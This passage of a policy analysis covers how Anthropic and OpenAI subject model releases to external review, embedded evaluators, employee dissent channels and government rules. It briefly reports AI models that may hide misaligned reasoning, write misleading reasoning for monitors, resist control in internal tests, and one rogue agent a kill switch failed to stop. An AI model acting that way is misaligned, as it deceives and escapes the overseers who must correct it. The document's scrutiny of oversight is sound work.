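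The review in Section 3.6 is the closest Anthropic's policy comes to requiring someone to present evidence against the company's conclusion. A reviewer who disagrees must say so, but unlike a named challenger, a reviewer who finds the argument adequate doesn't have to make the best case against it. Section 3.6 also doesn't require Anthropic to respond to the review or change anything because of it.

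### Why the review can finish after approval

If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report on 1 March and send it to the Board and the Trust on 3 March, Anthropic has to share it with external reviewers within a week, by 10 March. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. If they receive the report on 10 March, the 30 days would end on 9 April, more than five weeks after the two executives approved it.

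The delay is longer for many models because a Risk Report covers models that are already public. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the external review before the Board and the Trust examine the report, and that it may later require this. The directors would then have the reviewers' criticism when they examine the report. But they normally get the report after the executives have approved it, so the executives could still approve it without having read the review. Even when the Board and the Trust must approve a report themselves, the policy doesn't require them to wait for the external review.

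Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment on a draft before approval. This is useful, but these reviewers don't have to meet the rules on independence or publish their comments.

Thirty days is also short for work like this. METR spent about ten weeks on its first review for Anthropic. METR's website lists its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one published on 20 October and the other on 5 November. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of that model on 22 September.

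A review that ends after a release can still improve the next decision, and reviewers who had to finish before launch would feel some of the same pressure as the developer's staff. But to tell whether an independent reviewer agreed with a particular release, readers need to know when the review ended and what the reviewer knew by then.

### METR's first review

Anthropic tried external review before its policy required it. In the summer of 2025 it wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR, an outside organization, and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team each reviewed the report.

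The stress-testing team isn't independent, because its members work for the company whose argument they criticise. But they can talk to colleagues and see things that outsiders can't. Anthropic gave METR the team's draft, so METR could start with the doubts that insiders had already raised.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared with METR the unredacted report, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy in Opus 4. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its judgement would rest on, and asked it to confirm each one. One assumption was that Anthropic had not held back information that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

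METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether theirs would match. It had completed only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good because a company can't easily prepare staff for questions when they don't know what the company has already said.

The checklist led to an important correction. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, for instance by penalising some of its content. Such pressure can make written reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In safety-case terms, this evidence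 was an undermining defeater. Anthropic had the means to find it from the start, but did so only after METR asked a second time.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It still had three significant objections to the published report:

- Anthropic was too confident that the model could not hide misaligned reasoning.
- It was too confident that the model's awareness of being tested had not distorted the alignment tests.
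- It had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

METR didn't think these objections changed the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 had such limited abilities. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power went into newer models than older ones.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than the drop in the totals. Resolving them improved Anthropic's report, but readers of the published review see mainly the objections that remained, and learn little about how weak the argument was when the company first thought it was ready to share.

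### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR was more critical of the next report, about Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and again shared an unredacted version, along with a draft of the stress-testing team's review. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it had two major disagreements with the report's reasoning.

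METR had two concerns, one about the evidence that the model was aligned and one about the evidence that its abilities were limited. On alignment, Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth how often the model recognised them as tests, and some clearly misaligned behaviour had turned up elsewhere. On abilities, Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of its own employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

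Anthropic based its case on four general claims. METR agreed with two, mostly agreed with another, and was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was really "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding misaligned goals. METR still accepted the overall conclusion, but wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. The approvers could not have had that evidence before the launch, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show that it would have agreed on launch day.

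Private correspondence with Anthropic also changed METR's assessment. Anthropic had reported that, when told to complete suspicious side tasks, Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at doing so unnoticed. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also said that an automated search for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks. People did a basic check of those tasks and found nothing worse, and METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

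Both exchanges affected METR's judgement, but neither was in the report Anthropic's executives had approved. METR found the five redactions in that report reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could have published some of what one of them covered. METR did not assess whether the report should have included everything Anthropic had disclosed only in correspondence.

On 3 March Anthropic gave METR a revised report. On 12 March METR (2026) published a separate review of each version, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. METR (2026) did the same in May with its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. This is better than the pilot because readers can see what METR objected to before Anthropic made its corrections.

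### OpenAI's four agreements

A document reviewer depends on what the company chooses to write down. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November were its first large step toward doing so.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
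| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a broader assessment of monitoring is still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
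| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. These could serve as sub-claims in a safety case, so this work is closer to reviewing an argument than Apollo's three days of testing Astra were. But Apollo will not be assessing the claim that a particular model is safe enough to release.

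ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors get "deep access" to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. OpenAI hopes they will find failures it had not anticipated, and says the work also supports its promises under the September White House accord.

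UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI, and only employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or harm its intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable.

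Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that similar rules apply to Apollo's reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports one of Apollo's conclusions, but OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unwelcome. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team discarded an awkward test result. Apollo could look for the result in the files or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If it found nothing and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and that this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the engineer's account. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. It also gives OpenAI some control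 over whether Apollo can publish the evidence that is hardest to get any other way, because people often mention things in conversation that nobody wrote down.

These terms improve on a pilot last summer, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers were accompanied on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. The evaluators needed permission to disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

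### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but he says the agreements don't amount to employee-level access. The engagements are short, the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four partners is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, considers METR's assignment extremely narrow. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment.

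The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. An employee can usually ask colleagues on other teams about recent problems, without agreeing in advance on which claims to investigate. OpenAI's best defence is that this is a first phase. Calvin accepts that the collaborations are reasonable if they lead to broader ones, and Apollo described its own pilot as an ambitious first step.

OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which could matter most for releases. Transluce would learn how OpenAI uses the results of alignment tests when deciding whether to release a model. An outsider could then examine both the quality of the evidence and how well approvers used it.

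### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further, though so far with only one organisation. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it generally tries to share even that when there is a strong enough reason.

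Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access, and only METR has the top tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, is in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. In October, Anthropic was still at an early stage of its work with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

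Within five weeks, Anthropic had therefore kept most of its pledge with METR but hardly any of it with anyone else. It may be sensible to give a new evaluator limited rights until both sides have learned to work together. But a reviewer who needs the company's approval to publish isn't independent in the sense described in section 3.6, even if the company always approves.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that reviewers with employee-level access will face as many documents as employees do. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up and to leave some material unread. Access to everything makes it harder to claim that information was withheld from a reviewer, so a team this small should probably publish what it did not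 examine as well as what it did.

### Who selects, pays and controls publication

Anthropic compares its evaluators with bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than anyone outside. It admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks, choose their evaluators and can presumably decline to invite them back.

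| Arrangement | Who selects | What reviewers can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under section 3.6 | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | A nearly unredacted Risk Report and some answers to questions | The reviewer, within confidentiality rules, unless the Trust asks for a private review |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessors see | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
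| Lowest-tier evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Material on agreed claims, models and periods | Apollo, subject to redactions and the attestation rule |

Reviewers' financial independence is harder to compare. Anthropic's policy restricts reviewers' financial interests but doesn't say who should pay for a review. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can probably risk displeasing a developer. A smaller organisation might find that harder. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment closely resembles contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favour, but it is unusual for an auditor to review a company that recently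 considered buying it.

The most open conflict has been over who controls publication. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the sources' description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies reasonably fear losing trade secrets, but the details of how a developer trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence about the model's risk.

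Editing can also change a report without changing its conclusions. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public facts, while the researchers maintained that the main findings were the same. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for full independence, broad access to models, and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

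*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels to help readers tell strong reviews from weak ones. They range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. METR's reviews of Anthropic's documents probably belong towards the lower end, since METR had to take many of the company's answers on trust. Employee-level access could support a higher level because evaluators can check the answers themselves.

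METR has also tried writing the risk assessment itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then drew its own conclusions about each company, so it didn't have to start from a written argument for safety. The companies still decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than at each release. This lets METR warn that a developer is becoming more dangerous, but nobody has to read the report before approving the next model.

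## How employees object and what happens to their objections

METR's evaluators can examine most of Anthropic's internal systems, but they have to know where to look. An employee who helped build a model may already know which test went badly and which colleague was worried about it, but that knowledge helps the approvers only if the employee shares it.

An employee needs different channels for a disagreement, a breach and an external disclosure. An engineer who works on the filters for a model that is about to launch has a disagreement if she thinks the launch is a mistake even though everyone has followed the rules. She has a breach to report if she knows that her colleagues skipped a required test. If she believes that the public is in danger and wants to tell someone outside the company, she needs a channel for external disclosure.

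| What she wants to do | At Anthropic | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree with a release | Comment on the draft Risk Report; the policy requires no such comments for releases between reports | Discuss it with colleagues, or escalate an "AI Safety Concern" to the Compliance team |
| Report a breach | File a noncompliance report, under her name or anonymously | Tell a manager, Compliance, Legal or HR, or use the anonymous Integrity Line |
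| Warn outsiders | Raise safety concerns in public, which non-disparagement terms can't forbid | Report to a government authority without telling OpenAI first |

Many developers don't publish their rules for handling employees' objections. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, found in January 2026 that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not released their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier company had published.

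### Comments and noncompliance reports at Anthropic

Anthropic's noncompliance channel is for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, document its findings and protect the person who reported from retaliation. The Board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, so directors can notice if several people have made the same complaint without success. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it.

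Anthropic's separate Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy gives the details. The March 2026 version added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option should help people who have noticed something odd but aren't ready to accuse anyone. AIWI pointed out that the first published version wasn't a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic dealt with other kinds of misconduct under rules it hadn't made public. The channel did seem to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations as well as staff.

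An engineer who thinks Anthropic followed its policy but still made the wrong decision has no breach to report. Her best opportunity to object is to comment on a draft Risk Report, because the approvers, and later the directors, receive those comments. Anthropic asks mainly for weaknesses in the analysis. She can also write that she accepts the analysis but thinks the risk isn't worth taking, though Anthropic doesn't ask for such objections in its policy.

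An employee who wants to object may also be unable to see all the evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance and promised it to at least 200 employees instead. It explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it leaves fewer people who could notice that a conclusion rests on a weak passage. It also makes it harder to object anonymously, because anyone who objects to a restricted passage must be one of the people cleared to read it. The promise covers the final report, so many of those readers may see it only after the approvers have decided.

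### Safety concerns at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees object without alleging a breach. They can raise any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, other people or society. The policy's examples include gaps in red teaming or launch processes, and weak safeguards against known risks.

OpenAI prefers that employees first discuss such concerns with colleagues, who know the background. If that fails, they can go to Compliance, which reviews the concern with subject experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance may conclude that they are and end its review, or it may take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review isn't a formal investigation. It also asks employees who lose an argument to consider whether the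 decision was well intended, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

The review mostly checks how the decision was made. There is a good case for this approach, since safety researchers often disagree and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule an expert on the strength of a filter. But if the engineer reports that the filters are too weak, and the chief executive has already heard and rejected her argument, Compliance could close the matter without anyone explaining why she was wrong. NASA and the US nuclear regulator, by contrast, have formal procedures for professional dissent.

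OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and provide an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, even though a concern about a launch may be useless after the launch. AIWI judged that the 2026 policy had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, and it welcomed the separate category for safety concerns. But it found no way for an employee who disagrees with the outcome to appeal or go directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

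Members of the Safety Advisory Group may also disagree with one another. OpenAI's record of the group's reasoning could include a dissenting member's view, or only the reasons for the final decision. Under the Raising Concerns Policy, Compliance tracks the concerns it receives, but the policy has no rule about recording dissent within the group.

OpenAI executives seem to have put the release schedule ahead of at least one warning that employees raised through ordinary channels. On 29 October 2026, 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's treatment of its staff. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, their letter cites a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. The employees said that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models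 properly during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

This is a politicians' summary of a newspaper story, so the original exchange may have been more complicated. But the employees' point looks sound in hindsight. OpenAI has since said that its new monitors, tested on a replay of the incident, flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Monitors built after an incident are more likely to catch it, so this doesn't show that better monitoring in the spring would have done as well.

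### Agreements not to criticise

In 2024 the main argument was about whether people who had left OpenAI could criticise it. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company had asked departing employees to sign restrictive agreements and threatened to claw back stock options from those who didn't cooperate, and that Altman had to retreat from this policy. That June, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter about their right to warn the public. One current and one former DeepMind employee also signed. About half the signatories were anonymous.

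VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* sets out what the group wanted AI companies to do:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk;
- create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent organisations;
- let employees discuss risks in public if they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

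In July 2024, whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff who took concerns to federal regulators, and had required staff to give up their right to whistleblower compensation.

The companies have since partly met these requests. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. If it does use a non-disparagement clause, the employee may reveal that the clause exists. This is useful because otherwise nobody could tell whether a former employee was silent by choice. OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line in April 2024, according to its page on the *Raising Concerns Policy*, and tells employees that they may always report to the authorities.

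The request about confidential information has made the least progress. OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the media, as misconduct. For staff in the United States, it makes no exception for someone who has tried every internal channel. An engineer with confidential evidence therefore risks losing her job if she makes it public, even after her managers and the authorities have failed to act on it. However, a company could hardly let every worried employee decide which secrets to publish.

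### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets rules for what AI developers must publish and gives their employees some protection. As AIWI describes it, the law bars retaliation and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. During an investigation, the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates. It must also report to officers and directors on the channel's use every quarter and remind employees of their rights every year. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly commit to these updates, reports or reminders, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

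The law protects "covered employees", whom AIWI describes as those responsible for addressing critical safety risks. An engineer who works on filters probably qualifies, but a salesperson who happens to read an alarming message might not. OpenAI doesn't restrict who may use its anonymous channel for these reports, from which AIWI infers that the company counts everyone as covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had sought.

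OpenAI's policy directs staff to the California Attorney General's hotline for reports that the company has broken the law, including SB 53, or that there is a potentially catastrophic safety issue. An engineer who thinks a launch is unwise, but not illegal or potentially catastrophic, may therefore have no claim to protection under SB 53.

Other US protections are patchy. AIWI warns that courts may not enforce a company's own promise not to retaliate, since most American technology workers have contracts that let the employer dismiss them at will. The federal Dodd-Frank Act protects financial whistleblowers from retaliation only if they report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, not just to their employer. Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act when AIWI published its assessment in January.

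AIWI also cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that raising concerns internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure alone can't establish this. If 95 out of every 100 whistleblowers went to their employer first, about 95 per cent of retaliation cases would involve internal reports even if external reporting were equally risky. AIWI's resulting advice to see an independent lawyer early is still sensible.

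European law extends protection to former employees, contractors and job applicants, according to the EU appendix of OpenAI's policy. It can also protect disclosure to the media if the authorities or the company failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. An OpenAI engineer in Dublin may therefore be protected for going to a newspaper in circumstances where the policy would not protect a colleague in San Francisco.

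### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to Mediafax. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that examined it. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that used the term.

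*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* account carried in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security team asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. The security team found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with that person on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

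The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their firing, none in writing. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

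Wang says OpenAI's only stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They wrote that they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms while it was still developing its internal policies for the investigation. They also denied being the source of a news report about new model designs that are harder to monitor. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also claimed to have coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives.

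The letter asked OpenAI to bring in outside assessors as promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its researchers go on talking freely to others in the field. It also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess" where the limits are. The three worried that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied the next day. Its statement, which Financial Express reproduces in full, says a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It says OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, encourages critical debate about safety and forgives mistakes made in good faith. The company praised the three researchers' work, agreed with them that monitoring is important, and said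 it was completing contracts with outside assessors. It also told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

### What outsiders can't verify about the dismissals

Outsiders don't know what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled, who received it, or which rule OpenAI believes they broke. Disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but people also use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI's January policy says misconduct includes mishandling restricted data and using alternative communication channels without authorisation. It is less clear how these rules applied to people whose work involved talking to outsiders, especially if the company was still working out its procedures.

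Each side's denial is also weak evidence. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated against its critics would have strong reasons not to admit it. Researchers who had leaked secrets would have reasons to deny it too. Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less critical. To find out, an investigator would need to see how the company treated other employees who did the same thing.

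In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that OpenAI may have legal, ethical and practical reasons to keep its evidence private. But he thinks the company's record justifies some suspicion. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who says OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. That history makes the researchers' account more plausible, but it doesn't prove what happened to them.

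The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a 13 November deadline for answers. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

The dismissals may discourage objections even if they were justified. An employee who doesn't know what the researchers did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest response is to talk less to outsiders and perhaps to colleagues. Nobody has published a measure of this effect. The researchers' fears have not all come true, since OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors in November. It isn't publicly known whether any of the three researchers had filed a safety concern with Compliance or formally objected to a release, so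 the case is poor evidence of how OpenAI treats employees who take those steps.

### Leaving in order to object

Some employees have objected by resigning. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left after more than three years, around the time of the dismissals. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises the essay he then published in *The Atlantic*. He argued that OpenAI virtually guarantees failures by reacting to problems after they emerge. He cited the Hugging Face break-in and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts, who plan for failure with far more redundancy.

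Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible. He was criticizing the company's whole approach to safety, which he couldn't have expressed well in a comment on a test or a report of a breach. Fixing the particular failures he mentioned wouldn't have addressed that criticism.

Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of playing with people's lives. A resignation can attract far more attention than an internal complaint, and giving up a job suggests that the person means what they say. But the company has no duty to reply, and it loses a critic who knew its systems. The critic can no longer see new evidence.

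### The Axios report on unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

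Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some people at the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Researchers and employees told Axios they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

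Spokespeople for OpenAI and Anthropic replied without disputing that employees have doubts. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even when doing so has downsides, and gave the example of delaying the early training of a recent model to improve security.

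The report is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance because it has more than two dozen sources. Anonymity may also have let people describe worries they wouldn't have put their names to, particularly after the October dismissals. The report is therefore good evidence of serious disagreement about releases at both companies.

The article is much weaker evidence of how widespread that disagreement is. "Many" could mean dozens of people or hundreds, and reporters are more likely to hear from worried employees than from satisfied ones. Some of its sources were outside the companies, and readers can't tell which of them had seen the test results. The models also hadn't been released yet, so the doubts may have been part of an internal process that was working.

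The report also doesn't establish whether anyone had objected formally. One of the unnamed employees may have sent the approvers a detailed written objection and received a careful answer, while another may never have mentioned the problem to a manager.

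## What governments require before a model is released

No general rule in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing an AI model, even if its own employees are worried, like those in the Axios report. Several rules require the company to publish or file documents about the model, and some bring in outsiders to test it or to check the company's conduct.

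| Rules | Must anyone approve the release? | Who is responsible for the assessment? | Must an outsider review it? | Must anyone seek or disclose evidence against safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for developers that sign it | The developer must find the risk acceptable; no regulator has to agree | The developer, which must divide the duties among its directors, executives and staff | Outsiders must test the model, with two exceptions | Yes, in testing and in a report to the regulator |
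| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No regulator | The developer | No, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | The developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No regulator | The developer | From 2028, an auditor must check compliance every year | As in California; the auditor must also report material breaches |
| White House accord | No | The developer, under a committee of its board | Signatories promise to use an outside auditor or evaluator | Signatories promise to find and fix faults in their controls, but not to publish them |
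| Federal order of June 2026 | Not formally | The developer | Agencies may examine the model if the developer agrees | No |

### The European Union's Model Report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose advanced abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act requires these developers in broad terms to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, and a code of practice written by independent experts gives the details. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to show it another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

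The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows a developer that has signed it to release a model only after determining that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer sets its own criteria, which normally include measurable levels of capability, and decides whether the model meets them. It must add a safety margin, because tests may underestimate the model and people may get around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

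The company must explain its decision to proceed in a Safety and Security Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report has to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and describe how the company made the decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it. OpenAI didn't tell the public who approved GPT-6 Astra or what its advisers recommended, but officials at the AI Office may know more.

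A critic could use much of what the report must contain. The developer has to include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risks, the limitations of its safeguards, and its assumptions about how people will use the model. One example in the code is reporting that a model's chain of thought has become less legible, which was among the most worrying findings about Astra.

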